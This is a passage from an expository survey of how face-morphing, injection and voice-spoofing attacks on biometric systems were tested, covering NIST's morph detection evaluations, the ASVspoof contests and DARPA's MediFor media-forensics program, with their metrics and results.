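Suppose *α* is 0.3 and the corner of an eye lies 100 pixels from the left edge in A and 110 in B. In the morph, it lies at 103. If the skin there has a brightness of 120 in A and 180 in B, its brightness in the morph is 138. The software can also use different weights for shape and blending, which increases the attacker's chances.

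In the merged-photo scenario, a criminal wants to travel, and an accomplice with a clean record applies for the passport using a photograph that blends their faces. The accomplice's face should dominate, because an officer will compare the photograph with the person at the counter, but enough of the criminal's face must remain for the airport gate to match it. This can work because face recognition has to tolerate ageing, new glasses and bad lighting, and a threshold loose enough for all of those can also accept a second person. The passport passes every check for forgery because the state issued it and nobody altered it afterwards.

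The best morphs still need retouching by hand. Automatic morphs tend to show ghostly hair, double edges around the eyes or two reflections in one iris, and an attacker has to paint these out. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, promised to remove that work. The earliest attempt produced images only 64 pixels wide, while passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later versions reached 1,024 pixels. Morphs from these generators are clearly synthetic media, but it is debatable whether older ones count, since software merges two real photographs and a person retouches the result.

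### "The Magic Passport"

The idea of a face morphing attack is older than the demonstration. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, in *Face Morphing Attacks*, trace it to a 2004 conference presentation by Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham, and then to the 2009 draft of an ISO/IEC standard on evaluating biometric security. That draft listed morphed facial images among the possible weaknesses of a biometric system. It also warned that "a synthesised characteristic could be injected electrically during a replay attack". This warning that a synthetic trait could deceive a biometric system came eight years before the word "deepfake" existed, but it was one line in a list, and nobody built a test from it at the time.

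Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014), in *The Magic Passport*, showed that the attack was practical. The abstract is a story about a wanted man who spots cheap flights and phones a good friend. According to Raja, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, the experiment used only 12 morphs, made with free image-editing software: five from pairs of men, five from pairs of women, one from a man and a woman, and one from three men. The researchers compared each morph with other photographs of the people in it, using two commercial face recognisers, VeriLook and Luxand. Both systems matched every morph to everyone who had contributed to it.

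Twelve out of twelve is a small sample, but the result would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The pictures came from one research database, so the experiment could not show how often a morph would succeed against a real officer and a real gate. The three researchers later showed 80 morphs to 44 border guards and 543 other people. The guards wrongly accepted about 75% of the morphs and the others about 58%, so working as a border guard apparently does not make people better at comparing strangers' faces.

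Criminals were using morphed passports within about six years of the researchers describing the method. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, an official from Slovenia's Ministry of the Interior described passengers on a single flight in 2020 who had passed through automatic gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. They had each paid between €15,000 and €30,000 and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada. The researchers had instead imagined the method being used by a fugitive booking a holiday.

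### What NIST's tests show

Since June 2018, NIST has run a sequestered test of morph detectors. The test includes morphs made by secret methods. Some detectors search a single suspect photograph for traces of blending. Others, called differential detectors, compare the photograph with a trusted picture of the same person, such as one taken at an airport gate.

Early morph detectors performed poorly. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100. A University of Bologna program missed only 5%, but those morphs were made with techniques from the same university. After NIST printed and scanned them, as happens with paper passport photographs, the program's miss rate rose by 49%. Most other programs labelled nearly every scanned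 photograph a morph, including genuine ones.

Raja and colleagues had also worried that researchers kept testing detectors on morphs they had made themselves. Working with German and Dutch government agencies, they used six methods to make a sequestered set of 5,748 morphs from photographs of 150 people, and printed and scanned many of them. Anyone can submit a detector for testing through a University of Bologna website.

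In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, at a false alarm rate of 1%. On morphs from unfamiliar software, that could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90%, whichever software made the morph. Differential detectors generalise better because they usually use face recognition to compare identities, so they depend less on the traces a particular program leaves.

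According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan told a workshop in May 2026 that one leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine pair in 100. If a million travellers passed through an airport's gates and 100 of them carried morphed passports, the detector would catch about 72 of those and also flag about 10,000 people with genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The 100 is hypothetical, since Ngan and Grother (2025) call the prevalence of morphs unknown in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, and border officials found the known cases through ordinary checks. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would avoid holding up travellers and might also show how common morphs are.

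Improvements in ordinary face recognition have not solved the problem. Ngan showed that five leading developers had cut their error rates sharply over seven years, but their algorithms remained almost as vulnerable to morphs. A recogniser that gets better at matching a person to an old or blurry photograph may also get better at matching that person to a morph made partly from their face. Ngan was hopeful that work on telling twins apart would help, because twins and morphs pose a similar problem.

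Morphing also changed how researchers count successful attacks. The standard measure for presentation attacks is whether one impostor gets through, but a morph is useful only if every person in it matches. Researchers now measure the share of morphs that match all their contributors. In 2025 ISO/IEC published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 20059, on resistance to morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes the standard's method, which counts how many photographs of the contributors match a morph, and on how many recognisers, because a morph that fools every product repeatedly is a greater threat than one that fools a single product once.

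### Taking the camera away from the applicant

A simpler remedy than detection is to stop accepting photographs that applicants bring with them. Busch and colleagues argued in 2019 for an EU rule requiring officials to take every passport photograph live, as Norway and Sweden already did. They warned that morphs already in circulation would remain usable for at least ten years, and that Europe can't set the rules for other countries' passports.

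In 2018 an activist group, the Peng! collective, announced that it had obtained a genuine German passport with a photograph that merged one of its members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Germany's interior ministry first planned to have all passport photographs taken in government offices. Photographers protested, and the law that parliament passed in 2020 let them keep taking the photographs under certain conditions. Since 1 May 2025, applicants for German passports and identity cards have had to use a digital photograph, either taken at the office or sent there by a registered photographer over a secure connection. Adults who got a passport using a paper photograph just before the change can use it until 2035.

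Ngan and Grother also recommend trusted capture as one of the most effective defences, and they rate a staffed office above an unattended booth. Someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the booth's camera, so the booth needs presentation attack detection too. Busch and colleagues raised the possibility that an applicant could sit for the official photograph wearing a mask of a morphed face. With live capture, a morphing attacker therefore has to get a physical fake past a sensor that somebody else controls, as in the older attacks with gelatine fingers.

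### Video that never passed a camera

Banks and government websites increasingly let people enrol from home on their own devices, so an attacker controls the camera. In an injection attack, software on the attacker's phone or computer sends the verification program a video in place of the camera's signal. The video may be a deepfake of the victim that turns its head when prompted. Detectors for presentation attacks look for the edge of a mask, the grain of paper or the flicker of a screen. An injected video has none of these because no physical fake was placed in front of a camera.

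The second edition of the main standard, from ISO/IEC (2023), is explicitly limited to attacks at the capture device, so a product can do well in certification and still accept an injected video. In 2024, fifteen years after the 2009 warning about injected traits, the European standards body CEN published a technical specification for testing defences against them. An international counterpart began with ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Biometrics -- Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for a standard numbered 25456. NIST's revised digital identity guidelines, issued in 2025, added controls against injection and forged media.

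Research on injection attacks is also young. In May 2026, the *Final Agenda Spring 2026* (2026) of CITeR, a US university centre for identification research, listed a proposed project to build "the foundation for threat monitoring" of these attacks, on the same afternoon as a proposal on deepfake detection. Injection finally brought biometrics and deepfakes together. A line in a standard had anticipated it, but for most of the years in between, the community worked on attacks presented to the camera.

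### People outside the system

Biometrics researchers defined an attack as an attempt to violate the policy of whoever runs the system, whether or not that policy is just. By this definition, a thief with a gelatine finger is an attacker, and so is a dissident who wears a mask to defeat a government's street cameras. NIST's 2023 test scored some detection programs on how well they caught people trying to avoid recognition. The definition lets engineers measure a detector without judging the system around it, but their measurements leave out the harm done by a system that works as intended.

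The model represents genuine users only by the share whom the detector wrongly flags, but the consequences of a wrong flag can vary greatly. Someone whose phone fails to unlock types a code. At the end of Ngan and Grother's procedure for a suspicious passport application, the office rejects the application, keeps the photograph as evidence of possible fraud, and then asks for a new one. An innocent applicant may have to travel a long way for the new picture and may never learn why.

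The largest omission in this framing is people who never use the system. When someone puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, she has not enrolled in anything, and the forger is not trying to log in as her or interfere with a biometric system. The video harms her when her friends and employer see it, whether or not they believe it. A detector with an APCER of zero on every type of attack would not help her, because nobody would present the video to it. Researchers worked on identifying the person standing in front of a passport officer or border guard because that was what their funders, including passport offices, border police and intelligence agencies, wanted to know. Those funders had little reason to consider her case.

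## ASVspoof: testing voice recognition against fake speech

A bank that recognises customers by voice over the telephone does not control the microphone, so a caller can connect a computer to the line and feed it a synthetic voice directly. Since 2015, speaker-recognition researchers have been testing defences on fake speech that never passed through a microphone. Standards bodies did not specify tests for faces injected in this way until 2024.

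An attacker can fake a victim's voice with text-to-speech software, which reads out any text in an imitation of that voice, or with voice conversion software, which makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's. Both need recordings of the victim, though 20 short utterances were enough for most of the methods in the first contest.

### From a conference session to a contest

Evans, Kinnunen and Yamagishi organised a special session on the problem at Interspeech 2013, a speech research conference in Lyon. Their paper for it, *Spoofing and countermeasures for automatic speaker verification*, reviewed earlier attacks. In one experiment from more than a decade before, with only 20 speakers, synthetic voices raised a system's false acceptance rate from 0% to over 70%. In a larger experiment, with about 300 speakers, the rate rose to 91%.

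Researchers had also built detectors, but they had usually made the fakes themselves and so knew what to look for. Evans and colleagues called the resulting figures "at best optimistic", since a bank can't know in advance which software a thief will use. They wanted shared data with fakes from many programs, made with help from people who build speech synthesisers. Their paper already described an impostor, a target and a synthetic forgery, but it lacked a test.

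The test was ASVspoof, a contest named after automatic speaker verification (checking that a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to) and spoofing. The first edition ran from December 2014 to March 2015. Four of the five editions so far came with training data to match the test:

| Edition | Speakers in training / test | Fakes in the test | Baseline EER | Best EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25 / 46 | 5 synthesis or conversion methods from training, 5 new | none supplied | 1.21% |
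| 2017 | 10 / 24 | replayed recordings | 24.77% | 6.73% |
| 2019, injected speech | 20 / 48 | 2 methods from training, 11 new | 8.09% | 0.22% |
| 2019, replay | 20 / 48 | simulated replays | 11.04% | 0.39% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 400 / 737 | 16 new methods | 29.12% | 8.61%, or 2.59% with outside training data |

The rows can't show whether detectors improved from one edition to the next, because the recordings and the fakes changed each time.

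### S10

In 2015 the organisers made fake speech with ten methods, called S1 to S10. They gave entrants examples of the first five and put all ten in the test. Entrants ran their own programs on the unlabelled test recordings and sent back scores. This is weaker than a sequestered test because entrants had the test audio, but nobody could train a detector on labelled examples of the five new methods.

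*ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) reported that twelve of the sixteen teams that entered had an equal error rate (EER) below 1% on the familiar spoofing methods. On the new methods, the best team's EER was 2.0% and the average across teams was 9.3%.

One method, S10, caused most of the error. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues later reported its results separately in *ASVspoof*. The fourth-placed team had an EER of 0.003% on the other nine methods and 26.1% on S10. Practically all of its 2.6% average across the ten methods came from S10. Even the winner had an EER of 8.5% on S10, which accounted for about 70% of its average.

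The likely reason is how the organisers made the fakes. Eight of the ten methods used the same vocoder, a program that builds a sound wave from a numerical description of a voice. Four of the "new" methods shared that vocoder with the training data, so they were not entirely new. S10 used no vocoder. It joined short pieces of the victim's own recorded speech, so a detector that had learned to spot vocoders would find few signs of a fake. S10 also raised the error rate of a speaker recogniser the most, from 0.42% to 45.79%, which is close to guessing, and anyone could download the software that made it. In a separate comparison on part of the same data, 100 English-speaking listeners did worse than automatic detectors on every method except S10.

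The contest ranked teams by their average EER over the ten methods, so S10 counted for one tenth of the score. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that fraudsters would probably concentrate on whichever attack worked best. Under the worst-case rule that ISO/IEC later adopted for presentation attacks, the winning EER in 2015 would have been 8.5%.

Researchers soon built a detector with an equal error rate of about 1.1% on S10. They already knew S10 was the weak point, so the improvement shows that they could fix a known weakness, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector would catch the next unfamiliar method.

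### Replayed voices

The 2017 contest dropped synthetic speech and tested replay attacks, in which an attacker with no expertise plays a recording of the victim to the system. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues described in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* how volunteers around the world had recorded phrases on smartphones, which others then played back and re-recorded in different rooms with different equipment. Replays raised a recogniser's equal error rate (EER) from 1.76% to 31.46%. Only 20 of the 49 entries beat the baseline detector, and replays made with good loudspeakers and microphones were the hardest to catch. The organisers later found anomalies in the data and released a corrected version.

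In 2019 the organisers ran two contests side by side, one on synthetic and converted speech injected into the line and the other on replay. They simulated the replays on a computer to control conditions more closely. The best replay detector had an EER of 0.39%. The organisers had also hidden some real replay recordings in the test, outside the ranking, and on these the same detector's EER was 30.74%. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, reported similar increases for the other leading teams and attributed them to background noise in the real recordings. The better of the two simple baselines had an EER of 11.04% on the simulated replays and 12.73% on the real ones, where it beat all the leading teams' detectors.

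The injected speech in 2019 included fakes from neural networks, and listeners could not tell some of these fakes from real speech. The winning entry combined seven detectors and reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.22%, while the best single-detector entries had EERs of 4% or more. Surprisingly, entirely new methods were no harder to catch than familiar ones. The hardest method to catch, A17, was a variation that reused a component from the training data.

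### Putting a price on errors

The first two contests ranked detectors by EER, which evaluates the detector on its own. A bank would use the detector alongside a speaker recogniser, so a fake that the detector misses does no harm if the recogniser rejects it. *t-DCF* (2018) proposed the tandem detection cost function, which penalises the errors of the two systems together. ASVspoof adopted it in 2019 and kept EER as a secondary measure.

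Suppose a bank gets 1,000 calls, 950 from customers and 50 from thieves using cloned voices. The bank counts each customer turned away as 1 point of loss and each thief let in as 10. It can run its fake-speech detector at a lenient or a strict setting. Cloning program X fools the bank's voice recogniser 80% of the time, and program Y only 5%.

| Detector | Customers turned away | Fakes missed | Cost if thieves use X | Cost if thieves use Y |
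|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 400 | 25 |
| Lenient setting | 1% | 12% | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| Strict setting | 4% | 4% | 54 | 39 |

At the strict setting, the detector rejects 38 customers, at a cost of 38. It also misses two of the 50 fakes. If the thieves use X, the recogniser accepts 80% of the fakes the detector misses, so on average 1.6 thieves get in, at a cost of 16, which brings the total to 54.

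The detector's EER is 4% against both programs, but it is worth far more to the bank against X. Against Y the strict setting costs more than having no detector at all. The t-DCF takes the cheapest setting and divides its cost by the cost of a detector that gives no information. That makes 54/400, or 0.135, for X and 12.5/25, or 0.5, for Y, and lower is better. (The full formula also charges for the recogniser's own mistakes with customers and with impostors who make no attempt to fake a voice.)

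This explains why A17 had the worst t-DCF of any method in 2019 even though it barely affected the recogniser, whose EER rose from 2.48% to 3.92%. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated that for A17 the formula penalised rejecting a genuine caller 26 times as heavily as missing a fake. They concluded that A17 was a real problem in terms of the t-DCF. A bank could reasonably reply that it has little need to detect these fakes if the recogniser stops nearly all of them.

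The result also depends on a guess about how many callers are thieves. The example uses figures from ASVspoof 5, whose organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and set the penalty for missing one at ten times the penalty for rejecting a genuine one. If thieves were much rarer, nearly all of the total penalty would come from turning away customers.

### Harder tests

The 2021 edition supplied no training data matching its test conditions because the organisers reasoned that a bank would not have any either. According to the evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), they sent genuine and fake speech over telephone and internet-call networks. They also added a task of detecting deepfakes in compressed audio, which did not involve a voice recognition system. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, found that results on the telephone and deepfake tasks were close to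 those of earlier editions, which they considered extremely encouraging. Recordings replayed in real rooms remained difficult to detect.

Detectors did much worse on data from outside the contest. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Müller and colleagues in which detectors that were 99% accurate on ASVspoof had equal error rates above 50% on recordings from elsewhere, which is worse than random guessing.

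All the genuine speech in the 2015 and 2019 ASVspoof challenges came from people reading in a quiet, sound-absorbing room. The 2024 challenge, ASVspoof 5, instead used recordings by more than 4,000 speakers on all sorts of equipment. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) also describes a stronger attacker. The people who made the fakes could test them on stand-in detectors and adjust their software until more got through. Some then added a filter designed to confuse detectors. None of the 16 methods used to make fakes for the test appeared in the training data.

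The two baselines, both among the best detectors on earlier ASVspoof data, had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the contest's data reached 8.61%. Teams that could use outside data did much better, mostly by starting from large models pretrained on unlabelled speech. The best of these teams reached 2.59%.

That winning entry would have been useless if a bank had installed it unchanged. An EER is measured at a threshold chosen using recordings already known to be real or fake. The organisers also scored every entry at a threshold fixed in advance, which four earlier editions had not done, and the winner let through every fake. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the threshold was set for a different scale. The organisers encouraged teams to match that scale but did not require it, and a few simple adjustments might have been enough to fix the problem.

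### Current cloning tools and telephone lines

By late 2026 the ASVspoof 5 test was close to solved. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a company's detector, reports an EER of 0.14% and at least 99.9% detection for 15 of the 16 spoofing methods. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60%, ranging from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the method. These scores measure how well detectors catch speech from cloning software released in 2024 or earlier.

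Detection results vary much more with newer software. *RVCBench* (2026) covers current voice-cloning models. AASIST, the better of the two ASVspoof 5 baselines, had an EER of 0% on one of them and 57% on another, and a stronger detector scored 1% and 26% on the same two. Newer fakes are not always harder to catch. Where the benchmark includes two versions of a model (Fish, MOSS and Higgs), AASIST did better on the later one. An operator therefore can't tell from a detector's record on last year's models how it will do on this year's. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had circulated in 2024. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was on average 48% lower than on academic datasets.

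Telephone audio causes a different kind of mistake, in which detectors judge genuine speech to be fake. Phone networks save bandwidth by passing speech through a codec, which discards detail and rebuilds the sound at the other end, much as a vocoder does. The organisers of the 2015 contest had already warned that this might make detectors less reliable on genuine speech. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), a detector caught nearly all the ASVspoof 5 fakes, and its errors came from genuine recordings that had gone through codecs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that errors rose as codecs compressed more heavily. Two of the codecs mainly caused errors on genuine speech, while a third mainly helped fakes to pass.

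A bank that ignores this will lock out customers with bad connections. The damage can be modest if developers prepare for bad connections. The system with an overall EER of 3.60% stayed between 2.9% and 3.5% on most codecs, and reached 4.5% on speech that had passed through real telephones and Bluetooth devices. Researchers have also begun to collect more realistic calls. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) used calls placed from two smartphones, with the fake speech either injected or played through a loudspeaker. Podonos, a company that runs a public ranking of detectors, has released telephone versions of its 4,524 test clips. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nobody had published results on them by November 2026.

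### The call to a relative

ASVspoof originally focused on attackers who try to get into someone's account by fooling a voice recogniser. A fraudster who calls a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice to ask for bail money does not have to get past a recogniser, and nothing will check the call for fake speech unless her phone company runs a detector.

The t-DCF can't describe phone scams that use fake speech, since it applies only where there is a voice recogniser to protect. Todisco and colleagues acknowledged that EER might suit cases without one better. In the deepfake task of ASVspoof 5, the attacker posts cloned speech on social media, for example to defame the person whose voice was cloned. That widened the threat model to include people who have never used voice recognition, but it still left out the person who answers a scam call and pays.

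Someone who received a scam call would have to judge the voice by ear. In 2021 researchers played fakes from the 2019 ASVspoof contest to 472 people, who judged 72.8% of recordings correctly. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) describes a larger study, with 1,768 people and 138 speech generators. Accuracy was between 61% and 66% on the kinds of generator that were hardest to detect, which included commercial services. Those people knew that some recordings were fake, and they were not being asked for money.

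Experts may do no better. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners listened to genuine recordings and to clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. One recognised every genuine sentence but caught only 4 of 16 clones, while the other caught all 16 clones but accepted only 5 of 16 genuine sentences. Two examiners are too few to generalise from. More importantly, some clones scored as high as genuine recordings on the examiners' usual method, which measures how strongly a recording points to a particular speaker. A strong match therefore no longer shows that a human being spoke.

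### Who used the results

Researchers and companies were the main users of ASVspoof. Its data became the standard material for training and comparing fake speech detectors, and firms that sell these detectors, such as Neural Defend and Reality Defender, use its scores to compare their products. One of the organisers worked at Nuance Communications, a speech technology company. Pindrop, which sells phone security, sponsored the ASVspoof 5 workshop, and research funders in Europe and Japan provided public money.

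Little of ASVspoof's work reached legislation. The organisers' papers mostly end with plans for the next contest and don't propose an error rate that regulators could require. The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake by how the content would appear to a person, not by whether a detector can catch it. The contest results were also hard for officials to use, because the organisers published them under code numbers and let each team decide whether to identify itself. This probably made it easier for companies to enter, but a bank regulator who read that T45 had won in 2024 could not have told from the results table whose product it was. NIST, by contrast, publishes its face-morph results under the developers' names.

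## DARPA's Media Forensics program, 2015 to 2020

In autumn 2015 DARPA launched Media Forensics, or MediFor, to develop software that would judge automatically whether someone had altered an image or video. David Doermann, who later testified to Congress about deepfakes, set up the program. US intelligence analysts could once rely on pictures from the government's own collection systems, so they had little reason to ask where an image came from. By 2015 people worldwide were sharing pictures from their phones, and many had software that could alter images. DARPA wrote that the field "currently favors the manipulator" because good editing software was widely available, while forensic tools were unreliable, worked only on a small scale and checked only some aspects of a file.

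The attacker in this threat model is a hostile government or armed group that spreads propaganda, and the person to protect is the analyst who has to decide whether a picture has intelligence value. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA targets doctored images*, agencies tracking groups like the Islamic State wanted a quick way to check the millions of photographs that appeared online each day. The article cites a picture of a missile test that Iran released in 2008, which many US newspapers printed before anyone discovered that it was doctored. A forgery like that needs only a photo editor, so MediFor focused mostly on manipulated media at first. Its tests had no separate challenge on media made by neural networks until 2018.

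At a workshop in December 2018, Matt Turek, who was managing the program by then, described the adversary in terms of skill and resources. According to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Adversarial Attacks* (2019), he argued that forgers needed less of both than they had 20 years earlier. One person with a gaming computer could already make a convincing fake, though not reliably or on demand, and Turek expected that to change. MediFor could make convincing fakes harder to produce by checking many aspects of a picture at once, but it could not stop people from making fakes.

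### Three layers of integrity

Turek sorted the evidence into three layers. One of them, digital integrity, concerns whether the pixels and metadata are consistent. Signs of tampering include duplicated pixels, blurred edges around an inserted object, and traces of two cameras, which sensor-noise methods can reveal. Software can detect differences that no person would see, such as how different programs round numbers when they compress a picture. Digital evidence is strong, but heavy compression can destroy it.

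Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Shadows and reflections should agree with the light, and a moving boat should leave the right kind of wake. At the same workshop, Hany Farid analysed a video of a man who slides off a ramp and flies through the air into a pool. A body in free flight follows a parabola. Its path on the screen has a different shape if the camera views the flight at an angle, but an examiner can calculate which shapes a fixed camera could have recorded and compare them with the video. Such checks work only on some scenes, since a portrait against a plain wall may contain no shadow, wake or moving object to check.

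Semantic integrity concerns whether outside information contradicts what a picture supposedly shows. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* described a neural network that estimated temperature and humidity from a photograph's pixels. The researchers trained it on photographs with reliable dates and places, so they could look up the actual weather. If a photograph is captioned as a blizzard in Chicago but the network estimates 25°C, the caption is probably wrong. Semantic integrity checks were meant to catch genuine photographs with false captions, which traditional image forensics would not flag.

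An analyst with thousands of pictures can't read a separate report on each shadow and compression trace, so MediFor's software combined the results into a single integrity score and listed the evidence in an integrity report. Simple ways of combining detectors can raise the false alarm rate. Suppose three detectors each catch half of all fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated. A system that flags whatever any one of them flags catches 87.5% of fakes, but it also wrongly flags about 14% of genuine pictures. A better method has to weigh how reliable each detector is on the kind of picture in question, which Turek described as an unsolved problem. Turek said that combining detectors still improved results significantly.

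Turek thought forgers would find it difficult, if not impossible, to get all three layers right. That is plausible for a complicated scene, but a forger who chooses a simple scene has fewer layers to get right.

### Biometrics and forensics in the same teams

The $4.4 million that Route Fifty gave as the size of the four-year MediFor program was a single grant. Purdue University's *System Might Detect Doctored Images and Videos for the Military* (2016) explained that it went to a team led by Purdue, one of several in the program. MediFor eventually funded 11 teams, so the whole program must have cost considerably more.

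Purdue's team came from seven universities in the United States, Italy and Brazil. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* listed "computer vision and biometrics" and "digital forensics" among the team's skills. The team's leader, Edward Delp, had worked on identifying cameras from their photographs. Kevin Bowyer and Patrick Flynn of Notre Dame had long studied face and iris recognition. Mauro Barni of Siena wanted techniques that could withstand an informed adversary, and thought nobody had a satisfactory solution to that problem. Another team, from Binghamton, had the best score on the camera test in 2020. Jessica Fridrich's group at Binghamton had developed sensor fingerprinting. The other participants included the research institute SRI, the software company Kitware and the engineering company Honeywell. No organisation from the AI safety field was on the list of teams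 in the 2020 test.

The two fields also began to share methods. Farid told the workshop about a video in which Barack Obama appears to speak words that come from the actor Jordan Peele. Only the mouth is fake. Farid's group was building a model of how each world leader's face and head move during speech, which it called soft biometrics. The software would check whether the movements in a clip fit the person, much as a fingerprint reader compares a finger with a stored template. DARPA later turned similar models into a tool for checking videos of prominent people, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. The approach needs a model of each person it protects, and in 2018 Farid's group did not yet know whether it would work for people other than world leaders.

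### A record of every edit

NIST ran MediFor's tests every year from 2017 to 2020. To score a detector, the testers had to know exactly what had happened to each picture. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues wrote in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (2020) that working this out afterwards was nearly impossible. MediFor therefore had people record their edits as they made them, using a program written by the contractor PAR Government.

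The record of an image's edits is called a journal. Suppose an editor starts with a photograph of a street, covers a parked truck with background texture, pastes in a person from a second photograph and adjusts the colours. The journal contains both photographs and each edited version, with a link for every step that records the tool used and a mask showing which pixels changed. Testers can use the original as a genuine test item and the later versions as altered ones. They can also check whether a detector that flags the final picture marks the person or the area where the truck was.

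No test could cover every combination of edits. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing 70 editing operations at two strengths, with 125 examples of each, would take 17,500 pictures. But editors usually apply several operations to one picture, and pictures in the 2019 test had gone through about four on average. Covering every sequence of four would take 70⁴ × 2 × 125, or about six billion pictures, which they called "laughably over execution budget". They relied on software to produce more examples. In the main image test of 2018, people made 30% of the altered pictures by hand, software made another 31% by varying the recorded edits behind those pictures, and an automatic tool made the remaining 39%.

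The testers also challenged the detectors with forgeries whose makers had hidden their traces. In one part of the 2020 test, an editor blurred a whole picture, then added a false sensor fingerprint, then imitated the traces of a particular camera model. Each added step made the pictures harder for the detectors as a group to catch.

### What the systems had to do

Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, reported on 25 teams. Besides detecting altered pictures and videos, teams could try to mark the altered area, decide whether one picture contained part of another, or check whether a photograph came from a particular camera or event. The results of some of these tasks for 2018 and 2020 were:

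| Task | Measure | Best in 2018 | Best in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an altered image | AUC | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mark the altered area of an image | MCC | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Detect an altered video | AUC | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Match an image to a camera | AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Match an image to an event | AUC | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The measure for marking areas, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 if the marked area matches the altered one exactly and 0 if there is no relation between them. (The system with the best MCC in 2020 answered for 94% of the pictures.)

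Another task was provenance analysis, reconstructing an image's editing history from the image and others related to it. In 2018 each system received a picture and searched a collection of about a million images for those it was made from and those made from it. The best system found 90% of them within its first 300 results. Each system then had to draw the history as a graph of images and the links between them. The score was twice the number of correct images and links, divided by the total number in the true graph and the system's graph. If both graphs had five images and four links, and the system got four images and two links right, it would score 2 × (4 + 2) / (5 + 5 + 4 + 4), or 0.67. The best score in 2018 was 0.57.

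In open runs, teams downloaded the test items, ran their software on their own computers and sent back the scores. In sequestered runs, they gave the testers working software to run. All of Lee and colleagues' figures come from open runs, and the 2020 figures also come from the part of the data meant for open testing. NIST later found that open results were slightly higher than sequestered ones when the training and test items were of the same kind.

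A detector could also decline to answer. One that looks for inconsistent light on faces can't assess a picture of a bridge, and forcing it to guess would understate how well it works. NIST scored each system on all items and again on only the ones it answered, and published the share it had answered. In 2020 the best image detector by the second method had an AUC of 0.855 and answered 63% of the items. With about 20,000 pictures in the test, it declined roughly 7,400. An analyst who knew the detector couldn't assess those pictures could send them to a person or another detector. But if two systems decline different pictures, their scores by the second method can't be ranked against each other, because they cover different items.

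### Images, videos and GANs

Seventeen teams tried to detect altered images in 2018. The best AUC was 0.83, the second best was 0.75 and the median was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images, the best detector caught 47% of the altered ones. Four teams tried to detect altered videos. Their best AUC was 0.59, and the best detector caught 12% of altered videos at the same false alarm rate, when guessing would have caught 5%.

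The 2020 video result had an AUC of 0.92, but the system caught only 27% of altered videos at a 5% false alarm rate. It caught many more only at looser thresholds, where it would flag too many genuine videos to be useful. A University of Florence system reached an AUC of 0.987 and caught 94% at the same false alarm rate, but it could also read the videos' metadata. It would lose that advantage if an opponent cleaned up the metadata or a website stripped it.

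The 2018 tests included a challenge on media made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of image generator behind many early deepfakes. Lee and colleagues believed that no earlier evaluation had included one. The best AUC was 0.79 on 855 altered and 485 genuine pictures, and 0.74 on only 50 altered and 68 genuine videos. Lee and colleagues urged caution because many of the pictures also contained ordinary edits. If an editor had used a GAN to erase an object and then adjusted the colour balance, a detector might have reacted to the colour change. Another 126 of the altered pictures contained no GAN edit, because the testers wanted to compare GAN edits with ordinary ones.

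The same problem probably affected the 2020 results. Among 24 kinds of image edit, pictures with an area filled in by a GAN were the seventh easiest for the detectors to flag, but the filled areas were the hardest to locate, so the detectors were probably responding to something else in those pictures. Among ten kinds of video edit, deepfake face swaps were the third hardest to detect.

MediFor added GANs to its tests within months of the word "deepfake" appearing. It could do so quickly because it already had the journals, the editors and the scoring software, although its founders had planned them mainly for edited photographs.

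### Why the years can't be compared

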